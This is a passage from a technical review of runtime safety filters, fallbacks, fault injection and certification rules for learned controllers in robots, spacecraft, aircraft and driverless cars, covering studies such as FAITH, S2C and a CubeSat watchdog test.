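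On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention much less often than projection, even though projection changes each command the least. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection puts the machine at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves very few safe commands at the next step. Small numerical errors can then make the optimisation infeasible. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when their filter always selected the manoeuvre with the smallest change. Masking worked well with a short list of possible commands, but the rescaling version gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

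Hamilton and colleagues also found that switching to a backup during training produced better policies than barrier-function corrections did, but both studies used simple simulated tasks. A random safe command does little harm in hovering because the policy can correct its effect at the next step, whereas a random safe steering command on a motorway could be much more disruptive. Projection is still a sensible choice for a team that already has a valid barrier function.

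### FAITH and learned filters

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained both the filter and the policy for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, too many for the grid-based methods described earlier. A critic network, Q, predicts the worst future violation that a command will lead to, with positive values meaning harm. A second network learns a backup policy that keeps this harm low. A third network, the filter, learns to output a command u that minimises

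‖u − u_req‖² + λ·max(0, Q(x, u) + δ)

where x is the state, λ is a large penalty weight and δ a safety margin. If every command leads to harm, the same formula favours the least harmful one. The task policy trains through this filter with PPO and receives only the task reward.

In its first test, FAITH controlled a simulated object that had to stay within 1 m of a central point but earned more reward the closer it got to points 2 m away. When the object started from a recoverable state, FAITH kept it safe in every episode and scored −220.6, close to the mathematically optimal controller's −219.4. In a simulated driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, FAITH again had no violations, while all the other methods had some.

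The humanoid had to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. In a second task, it was also pushed at the start. The baselines were a walking policy with no filter and the same policy filtered by a barrier function for a simplified model of the robot, with different values of the constant α. Each result comes from 4,096 simulated episodes.

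| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier function, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier function, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier function, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Barrier function, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
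| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had about 2 unsafe episodes, compared with 12 for the barrier function that earned nearly the same return. In the push task, FAITH's lead of about one percentage point could be chance. Its return was lower in that task because the robot often let itself fall away from the protected area, and falling did not count as unsafe. The barrier-function baselines used a policy that had never trained through a filter, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of FAITH's filter.

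In the ablations, training the driving policy without the filter and adding the filter afterwards cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the safety rate from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained through the finished filter did almost as well as the original. The filter was also sensitive to how it was trained. On the simple moving object, leaving out data from the backup policy cut the safety rate to 84%, and reducing the penalty weight to a quarter cut it to almost zero.

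Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAITH's learned filter has no formal guarantee, unlike a derived barrier function. They also ran it on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, but only as a demonstration, and did not count failures.

### Filtered training for competitive robots

An opponent can look for situations in which a policy and its filter work badly together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two four-legged robots that each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The paper's method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The policies then learn by playing each other with the filter on, and the same filter stays on after training.

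The team compared S2C with four methods that train policies for safety and game play at the same time, and also tested those policies with S2C's filter added. The table covers a version of the game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
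| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Penalty that adapts to a limit | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| S2C, trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four methods safer but made three of them win less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept outputting unsafe commands, so the filter interrupted their play. In the version where both robots attack, win rates changed by at most 7.4 percentage points.

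The paper's main claim is that S2C's policies are harder to exploit. Exploitability is how far a policy's result falls below the value of the game when it faces the best possible opponent. In the version where both robots attack, the strongest tested opponent's win rate against S2C was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against the other methods, this margin was 54 to 75 points. The opponents all came from the nine tested methods, however, and one trained specifically to beat S2C might do better. Wu and colleagues' proof that a policy like S2C's cannot be exploited assumes a perfect filter and an opponent that also plays safely. Their filter is learned, and about 10% of S2C's games in this version still included a violation.

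In hardware tests, a person played against the robot ten times in each role. S2C scored in 7 of 10 attacks and defended successfully in 7 of 10 defences, compared with 5 and 6 for the best of the other methods. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. Violations also occurred in two of S2C's attacks and one of its defences with its filter switched on.

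## How the checks themselves fail, and how those faults are found

Every guarantee described so far depends on five assumptions: the state estimate is correct, the model matches the machine, the actuators are strong enough, the software answers in time, and the constraints cover every hazard that matters. Some papers list their assumptions. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026), for example, assumes exact knowledge of the state, a known limit on computing time and enough control authority. When an assumption fails, the filter often keeps running without raising an alarm, because its calculation is still correct under the original assumptions.

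### A wrong state estimate

A filter can check only the estimated state. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why this makes an ordinary filter unsound. By the time the estimate reaches the boundary of the recoverable states, the machine may already have crossed it. The estimation error also changes as the machine moves, so a margin that is large enough now may be too small a few seconds later.

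Rober, Jia and How (2026) demonstrated the problem on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only odometry, which estimates position from the robot's motion. The odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in 3 of 10 runs with a standard barrier-function filter and in none of 10 with a filter that allowed for the error. Ten runs per filter are too few to rule out chance, but the simulations show the same pattern. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per setting, the standard filter allowed violations in 0.1% of flights with small errors and 17.7% with errors three times as large.

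A fixed margin helped, but at the larger error the stronger of two settings still failed in 3.8% of the flights. Another filter accepted a command only if it was safe for every position the aircraft might be in. This prevented all violations, but 2% of the flights ran out of time, because a swerve that is right for one possible position can be wrong for another. This filter also took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.5 for the standard filter. The team's learned filter had no violations or timeouts and took about 0.6 milliseconds, but it has no formal guarantee.

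All these robust filters need an error limit set in advance. On the Go2, the team already knew about the drift and the added error, so they set the limit to cover both. On another robot, an unexpected wheel slip or a displaced camera could cause an error larger than the limit.

Paudel and Borquez instead include the estimator's current uncertainty in the reachability calculation. The margin then grows where measurements are poor, for example when a car is far from the beacon it uses to locate itself. Their guarantee limits the probability of a violation at each instant but not over a whole journey. If the limit is 1% and the errors at 100 moments are independent, the risk of at least one violation could be as high as 63%.

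A state estimator's output can sometimes show that the estimator is failing. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) reports that failing estimators produce velocities with more rapid fluctuations than the smooth ones from healthy estimators. An alarm based on these fluctuations could reset the estimator or switch to another, but it may miss a slow drift, which can also be smooth. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that gradual faults such as calibration drift can make a system react late or switch back and forth between modes.

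### A wrong model

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 2 m/s and its filter is designed for braking of 1 m/s². The calculated stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 4/2 = 2 m, so the filter applies full braking 2 m from the wall. If a wet floor reduces the true braking to 0.7 m/s², the vehicle needs 4/1.4 = 2.86 m to stop. The filter still applies full braking at 2 m, as designed, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s.

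The error shows as a difference between predicted and measured motion. After half a second of full braking, the speed should be 1.5 m/s but is 1.65 m/s. By then it is too late to avoid the wall. A gentle stop at 0.5 m/s² earlier in the journey would not have revealed the problem, because the brakes can still deliver that much. Engineers would have to test full braking at a safe distance from the wall.

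A robust margin replaces the expected braking with the weakest braking that engineers consider credible. With 0.7 m/s² in the formula, the filter brakes 2.86 m from the wall, and the vehicle stops in time whenever the true braking is at least that strong. The margin also causes false interventions, because on a dry floor the vehicle could safely have continued for another 0.86 m. The highest permitted speed at any given distance from the wall falls by about 16%, or by 29% if engineers want to cover braking as weak as 0.5 m/s².

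Adding a fixed distance works less well here, because the shortfall grows with the square of the speed. An extra half metre is enough for the weaker brakes up to about 1.5 m/s, but at 4 m/s the vehicle needs an extra 3.4 m. Some filters adjust the margin during operation. The review of contingency planning describes one by Yun and Azizan that widens the margin as the estimated measurement uncertainty grows. This avoids some false interventions, but the margin will be too small if the system underestimates that uncertainty.

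### Too little control authority

A safety condition can also require more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose a machine has two thrusters, whose commands u₁ and u₂ can each range from −1 to 1 and must satisfy 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ ≥ 1.2. The largest possible value of the left side is 1.4, so a safe command exists. If the second thruster fails, the largest value is 0.8 and no command is safe.

Software can make this comparison before it searches for the best command. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) tests such methods on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 inputs. In 640 of them, no permitted command satisfied the safety condition, and one of the algorithms identified all 640. Once the software identifies such a case, the system can start its fallback immediately.

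The comparison uses the actuator limits stored in the software, so it will not reveal a dead thruster unless another component detects that the machine is not responding, as when InnoCube's X-axis wheel did not follow its commands. Engineers can reduce the danger with spare actuators, or by keeping the machine in states where it needs only part of its available force.

### A late answer

A correct command can become dangerous if it arrives late, because the software computed it from an old measurement. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) distinguishes two effects of a program that runs too long: it misses its own deadline, and it can keep other programs off the processor so that they miss theirs. An operating system can prevent the second effect by giving each program a time budget and pausing it when the budget runs out.

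The team deals with the first effect by adding a temporal enforcer, a short verified routine that sends a safe default command just before the deadline. If the main program may run for 8 milliseconds and the enforcer needs 1, the operating system reserves 9 milliseconds and starts the enforcer after 8. The main program may still finish later, in which case the system must check whether its result is too old to use.

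The team tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The safety checker itself was the component that ran late. It used a general-purpose logic solver, and the team never obtained a guaranteed limit on the solver's running time. When the solver took too long, the enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence.

Commands can also carry an expiry time, after which the machine may no longer execute them. Suppose the vehicle above is 2.4 m from the wall and needs 2 m to stop. At a steady 2 m/s, it uses up the spare 0.4 m in 0.2 seconds, so permission to hold this speed should expire by then. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives a rule for renewing such permissions. For example, if a renewal takes up to 0.15 seconds and the system checks every 0.1 seconds, the renewal must start while more than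 0.25 seconds remain. If 0.1 seconds or less remain, the fallback takes over.

These rules need an upper limit on computing time, which engineers should measure on the machine's own processor. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), the adaptive cruise control filter and its policy together took about 2 milliseconds per step on an ordinary CPU, but the paper makes no claim about a car's hardware. Space processors are typically much slower than current ones on the ground, so Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues ran learned controllers and their protection on radiation-tolerant processors in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024).

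A filter can also run its calculation less often. The method in the neuromorphic paper starts a new calculation only when waiting longer could let the safety margin run out before the calculation finishes. In a spacecraft experiment, it solved 142 optimisation problems instead of 2,401, and the minimum safety margin was the same.

### A hazard missing from the constraints

A filter cannot prevent a violation that nobody defined. FAITH's humanoid robot often fell over while avoiding a protected area, because falling did not count as unsafe. Zhong and colleagues state that their robots' geometric model must be conservative and the estimate of free space must be reliable. They exclude unmodelled payloads, sensor blind spots and soft obstacles from any guarantee. The Cruise robotaxi had a similar gap because its model of the scene no longer included the pedestrian under the car.

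Engineers can't find such a gap in the filter's own records, because every command passed. They have to measure harm separately, for example by recording every contact and fall during tests, including those that no constraint covers. Before testing, they can also look for missing constraints by working through categories. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) list constraints on the machine's state, on resources such as fuel, power and temperature, and on operations, such as forbidden zones and communication windows. Working through such a list makes omissions less likely but can't prove there are none.

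### Faults shared by the policy and the checker

A second check adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can repeat the planner's error when both use the same corrupted camera stream, map or internal representation. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000. A checker that uses the same camera misses the same obstacle, even if its proof is sound. If the checker instead uses a radar that also misses one in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both fail together once in a million encounters. But if heavy rain also blinds both sensors once in 20,000 encounters, they fail together about 50 times as often.

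*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace system for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate the same position from GPS, from line detection in camera images and from inertial sensors, and the system uses the monitor with the highest confidence. Depending on the result, the system lets the aircraft continue, slows it down or stops it. Slowing down gives the estimates time to improve and avoids unnecessary stops on a runway.

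The monitors are not fully independent. The visual monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best GPS or visual estimate, so an error in line detection can spread to both other monitors. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can when the task is measuring distance from a painted line, but it is much harder when the task is recognising a pedestrian in the dark.

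A fallback on a separate processor also needs its own power and access to the sensors, because otherwise one fault can affect both computers. Zhong and colleagues keep the checker and the stopping controller on the robot, while the learned ranking of motions may run on a nearby server. If the connection fails or the ranking is too old, the robot continues without it, using the policy and the checker.

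### Falsified measurements

An attacker can choose the error that does the most damage, so failure rates measured in normal operation do not apply to attacks. If someone alters a camera feed to remove an obstacle, a policy and a filter that both use that feed will treat the road as clear.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) analyses this problem for learned controllers of mobile phone networks. An attacker does not need to forge data, because a phone can create an unusual condition and then report it accurately. Authentication proves which device sent a measurement, but not that the measurement represents normal conditions.

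A monitor can still work if the measurements the attacker cannot influence are enough to distinguish safe from unsafe states. Otherwise the attacker may be able to make a safe and an unsafe situation produce identical measurements, and then no algorithm can tell them apart. In the road example, suppose the camera shows no obstacle, the radar shows one, and the attacker could have altered either. A cautious system brakes, which prevents a collision if the obstacle is real but also lets the attacker stop the car at any time by faking one. A sensor that the attacker can't reach would prevent both the collisions and the false stops.

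### When the checker finds no answer or crashes

A checker can fail to approve a command because no safe command exists, or because a noisy measurement has made the calculation impossible for one step. *FastBridge* (2026) adds that a filter that runs at discrete time steps can find no solution even though the underlying safety condition has one. Its filter, designed for fast quadrotors, then applies a backup command that it has already shown to be permissible. The multirotor filter in *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) instead continues its last certified plan.

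A stored plan covers only a limited time. If it contains ten commands and the machine executes ten per second, it lasts one second. The last command should therefore leave the machine stationary or in another state that it can hold without the checker. The plan is also valid only if no new obstacle has appeared since its approval.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses to a rejected command: holding still, retreating from the hazard, searching a fixed list of alternatives and computing the closest permitted movement. If the last method finds no acceptable correction, the robot falls back to holding still. Fallbacks are not always safe, so engineers have to test them separately. The cruise-control study found that emergency braking could itself violate the safety constraint.

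A crashed checker cannot start a fallback, so another component must detect that it has stopped responding. For example, a small timer near the actuators can require a new approval every 0.1 seconds and start the stored stop if none arrives. The timer must not treat a missing approval as permission, because every command after a crash would then reach the motors unchecked. It should also reject an old approval that a frozen computer sends repeatedly, which is another reason to give approvals an expiry time.

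### Watchdogs

A watchdog, as Hobbs and colleagues use the word, predicts when a learned controller's performance is about to get worse. Unlike a safety filter, it only raises an alert and does not change commands. It can warn of trouble before any command is unsafe, but the warning may be wrong, and somebody has to decide how the system should respond to it.

The team's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the neural network's internal values while it computes a command to predict how well the network is performing during operation. Engineers fit the model to simulation data, in which they know how well the network performed. BetterNet also gives an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from the simulated ones and the prediction is therefore less reliable.

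A familiar but difficult situation produces a poor performance prediction and a low outlier score. An unfamiliar situation may produce a good prediction, which deserves little trust if the outlier score is high.

### The Aerospace Corporation's satellite test

Hobbs and colleagues tested the watchdog with data from a satellite flight. Their network ran on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox, in low Earth orbit. The network chose pointing directions and was meant to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. These two requirements could conflict as the Sun moved relative to the satellite's orbit.

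The team, led by The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit, trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite. It ran thousands of simulations with that model, including searches for unusual combinations of conditions that might cause a failure, and then used a more detailed simulator.

Next, the team ran the network on the same type of processor as the satellite's while another computer simulated the satellite. The simulator sent measurements to the processor, received the resulting command and calculated the next state, so the team could observe the effects of a series of decisions. The team ran ten of these tests and found an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. They also found that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. They corrected both problems on the ground.

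Eight more tests added physical reaction wheels and a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The team skipped tests on moving robots, which other projects use to imitate a spacecraft's motion, because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data.

In orbit, the network followed the target direction until the Sun came too close. It then turned the sensor away, keeping it the required 45 degrees from the Sun. At about 1,250 seconds, this took the sensor more than 30 degrees from its target, so the satellite no longer met the pointing requirement. The watchdog's performance score had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, while the outlier score stayed low.

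This result is promising, but it also shows why an alert should not automatically disconnect a controller. The network missed its pointing target because it was correctly avoiding the Sun, and a fallback that restored the pointing would have exposed the sensor to the Sun. The low outlier score fits this explanation, since the simulations included similar conflicts. One successful warning is also not enough to estimate how often the watchdog raises false alarms or misses failures.

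The ground tests matched the flight closely, with an attitude difference that was usually below 5 degrees and was largest while the satellite settled after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. It is good evidence that the simulator is accurate, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the exact path days in advance.

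The flight results give little information about the satellite's safety filter. Hobbs and colleagues leave fully describing and analyzing its performance to later work. They also mention adding faulty sensors and actuators to the hardware tests, but had not yet done so.

### Fault injection and a test list

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe whether the protection responds as intended. This is often the only practical way to test components that rarely act. InnoCube's Safety Cage, for example, never tripped in orbit because the network never behaved in a way that required it to.

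The simplest way to test a check is to make the learned controller perform badly. Cofer's team trained a network only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and it steered badly enough for the monitors to intervene. The presentation shows individual runs but gives no failure rate. Rober and colleagues introduced a fault into the state estimate by shifting it 15 cm. Engineers should also test the checker directly by stopping its program, delaying its output or giving it a problem with no solution.

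Testing with random faults can miss rare but plausible sequences. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead search for the most likely series of image disturbances that makes a network-controlled aircraft fail while taxiing. The failures they found required more likely disturbances than the failures found by the comparison methods, which makes them more relevant to real operation.

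Collision rate alone is not enough to judge a controller that uses a collision checker. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a robot that chose at random among the motions its checker allowed collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a robot with a learned ranking and no checker. But the random robot completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22% of episodes. Tests should therefore also record task success, false interventions, delays and how often each fallback succeeds.

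A test list for the whole arrangement could look like this:

| Injected fault | What should happen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller sends maximum, random or frozen commands | Limits and filter keep the machine safe | Violations, time spent under the fallback |
| Position estimate jumps or slowly drifts | Margin grows or an alarm starts the fallback | True clearance, measured by a separate instrument |
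| Brakes deliver 70% of their assumed force | Machine still stops in time | Stopping distance at several speeds and loads |
| One actuator stops responding | System detects the loss and chooses a manoeuvre it can still perform | Time to detection, remaining control authority |
| Checker answers late, finds no solution or crashes | A safe default takes effect before the last approval expires | Longest time without a valid command |
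| Camera misses an obstacle or shows a false one | A different type of sensor detects the disagreement | Missed obstacles, unnecessary stops |
| Payload or obstacle is absent from the model | Machine slows down, stops or asks for help | All contacts and damage, including those no constraint covers |
| Fallback starts while a sensor it needs has failed | A simpler fallback takes over | Successful recoveries |
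| Person receives an alert while busy with another task | Machine stays safe until the person has control | Slowest takeovers, quality of control afterwards |
| No fault | Learned controller works with few interruptions | Task success, false interventions, watchdog alarms |

Engineers should also test faults in combination. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall at 2 m/s begins braking 3 m from it. With brakes at 70% of their assumed force, it stops in 2.86 m. With normal brakes and a 0.3-second delay, it stops in 2.6 m. With both faults, it needs 3.46 m and hits the wall.

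## Why high-risk missions keep conventional control and human takeover

Tests like these find faults, but they cannot show that the remaining faults are rare enough for a mission where one failure can kill people. Engineers give three other reasons for keeping a conventional controller and a person who can take over: formal proofs about neural networks are limited in scope, learned controllers can degrade outside their training range, and some losses are irreversible. Most of these arguments are stronger for the conventional controller than for the person.

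### How much testing a low failure rate requires

If a controller fails with probability p on each flight and the flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. For small n the exact value is slightly lower, so the bound for the X-62A's 21 flights was 13%, not 14%.

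The same rule applies to operating hours. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a team needs about 30 million hours without a failure. That is more than 3,400 years for one aircraft, or almost three and a half years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. For catastrophic failures in large airliners, regulators expect a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

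Retraining makes earlier test hours less useful, because the new network may fail where the old one did not. The X-62A's flights, for example, did not all test the same controller. Simulation can supply the hours, since 1,000 processors running 100 times faster than real time would finish 30 million hours in less than two weeks. But the result would be a bound on failures in the simulator, which contains only the faults and weather that somebody modelled.

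The testing argument is weak on its own because it applies equally to conventional software. Nobody tests a conventional autopilot for three billion hours before approving it. Engineers rely instead on design assurance, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and checking that code. They cannot do this with a trained network, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. The testing argument therefore favours conventional control only because design assurance provides other evidence that conventional software is safe.

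A fallback makes it practical to gather the required evidence. Suppose the fallback has to take over from the learned controller less than once in 1,000 hours, and fails in less than one in 10,000 takeovers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the machine is lost less than once in 10 million hours. Showing the first rate takes 3,000 hours of operation without a takeover, and showing the second takes 30,000 successful takeovers, which can be short and triggered deliberately.

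Independent failure is a strong assumption, since an icy road can both cause a network to make errors and lengthen the braking distance. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to avoid this assumption in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If the second component is simple enough that it may have no faults, engineers can multiply the first component's failure probability by the probability that the second is imperfect. This is a good reason to keep the fallback simple, because nobody could plausibly claim that a large network is free of faults.

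### What formal verification covers

Verification software is designed to prove that a property holds for every input in a range, instead of testing samples. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the software has to consider two cases per unit. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most of them quickly, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

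*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of networks of this size that use five inputs to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can handle networks with millions of weights, but they mostly check narrower properties, such as whether slightly changing the pixels of one photograph changes the label the network gives it.

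These proofs cover a single output. To prove that a controller keeps a machine safe, the software has to follow the whole loop, from a set of possible states to all resulting commands and then to all possible next states. It encloses each set in a simpler shape that is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the shape 5% too wide, it is more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps. The shape may then overlap an obstacle that the machine could never reach, in which case the software cannot prove that the controller is safe.

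This is why the proofs cover only short periods. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, a 2023 comparison of such tools by Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, included a five-second quadrotor problem with 12 state variables. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues still considered the methods impractical for complex spacecraft control.

Engineers can avoid the time limit if they find an energy-like function that always falls, like V in the first section. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained networks together with such functions in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* and verified the results, including for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The proof covers all future time, but only for the modelled machine inside the verified region.

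Engineers also cannot express some properties as exact formulas, and faster tools will not change that. "Stay 2 m from the wall" is an inequality, but nobody has an exact formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". The verification argument for a conventional fallback is therefore strong when the fallback has to brake, hold an attitude or pull up from the ground, and much weaker when it has to interpret a scene.

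### Learned and conventional control during re-entry

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), Fabisch, Laux and colleagues from Airbus and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence tested how learned controllers perform outside their training range. They simulated a spacecraft descending from 93 km to 10 km while slowing from 7.4 km/s to about 150 m/s. The controller moved two flaps and fired thrusters to hold the required angles to the airflow.

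The conventional controller was proportional-integral-derivative (PID), which adds an integral term to the rule in the first section. Its gains changed with speed and air pressure, and engineers had calculated them at 21 points along the planned descent.

The first networks were trained with the vehicle in its standard condition. The best one outperformed the PID controller in that condition, but it became much less reliable when the descent began at a different attitude. It also handled changes in the vehicle's mass distribution less well. However, the PID controller's performance dropped sharply when the flaps responded at less than about half their normal speed, and the networks handled this better.

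The team then trained new networks with random variations in starting attitude, mass, mass distribution and flap speed, and tested every controller under 100 combinations of conditions. The ranges in the table cover three training runs. The 98th percentile is the error that the controller exceeded 2% of the time.

| Controller | Descents completed | Angle of attack, median error | Angle of attack, 98th percentile | Sideslip, 98th percentile |
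|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° | 0.57° |
| PID plus a learned correction | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.65–0.85° |
| Network alone | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° | 1.76–2.03° |

Learned controllers are fragile outside their training range, but engineers can widen that range, and conventional controllers have a limited range too. Conventional engineering could also achieve a higher success rate than 79%, because the engineers tuned this controller around the planned descent. The learned controller's 100 successes in 100 descents are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, which is far too high for a crewed mission. The team also chose the limits of the test conditions, so the tests don't cover faults that nobody thought of.

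Fabisch and colleagues prefer the PID controller with a learned correction to the network alone, although the network completed more descents. They propose a supervisor that could limit the correction and switch it off in unfamiliar conditions, leaving only the verified PID controller running, but they report no test of this arrangement. It could easily backfire with slow flaps, an unfamiliar condition in which the PID controller failed particularly often. Engineers therefore need to test a fallback under the conditions that will trigger it.

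### Losses that cannot be undone

If InnoCube's monitor trips, the team can correct the network and try again. That isn't possible after a controller steers one spacecraft into another, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the debris can endanger satellites in other orbits. They suggest that early experiments focused on attitude control partly because its risks, such as badly pointed solar panels or antennas, are manageable.

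Irreversible losses also create a "trust gap". Operators will not fly a learned controller that has had too little testing, but the controller cannot get that testing without flying. Protection narrows this gap by letting the controller fly while another component prevents the worst outcomes. This is perhaps the most practical argument for a fallback, and developers of learned controllers have as much reason to accept it as their critics do.

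But conventional control is not always the safer choice when a loss would be irreversible. In Shojaei's simulations of reversed actuators, the learned controller usually recovered and the conventional one never did. When switching to the fallback can also lose the spacecraft, engineers have to compare the probability of loss with and without the switch.

### Which rules are binding

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, translates these arguments into design rules most directly. It treats the learned controller as a "complex function" that has not been assured by the usual aviation methods. The designer surrounds it with an input manager that checks data for consistency, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. These components, but not the learned controller, must meet the level of assurance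 set by a safety assessment.

The standard also requires designers to state the protection's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can resolve it. If a drone's monitor needs GPS and its recovery manoeuvre needs 100 m of altitude, the protection covers only flight above 100 m with GPS.

F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function but does not require one, so a conventional controller is not always needed in that role. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it, and its "shall" clauses bind only those who claim to comply. According to F3269, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions when ASTM wrote it. ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026.

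In Europe, general rules for machine learning in aviation were still proposals in September 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first set in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

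Reinforcement learning and operations without a person present appear only in a separate document, the proposed third issue of a concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to August. That paper is guidance, but EASA has already applied its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant concerned. The EU's AI Act is law, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act relies mainly on sector legislation to introduce its requirements for civil aviation and motor vehicles.

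In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It said the person needs training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover, and that regulators should ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal situations. The operator's role in Uber's test car would not have met this standard, because the alert came far too late.

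The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a similar view but has not issued comparable draft rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan and not a regulation, requires evidence that the technology is safe before aviation uses it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which keep adapting and may not stay as safe as they were originally. Ordinary airworthiness regulations still apply however the controller was produced. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report covering work up to September 2024, concludes that certification still needs significant advances and recommends new standards specific to AI.

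In 2024, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a *Machine Learning Handbook* on developing and verifying learned functions for spacecraft. The organization's handbooks are only guidance, but its standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract.

### Driverless taxis

The best evidence against the need for a standby person comes from Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driving seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, measured the taxis' crash rates against human benchmarks for the same areas. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries (95% confidence interval 39%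 to 99%).

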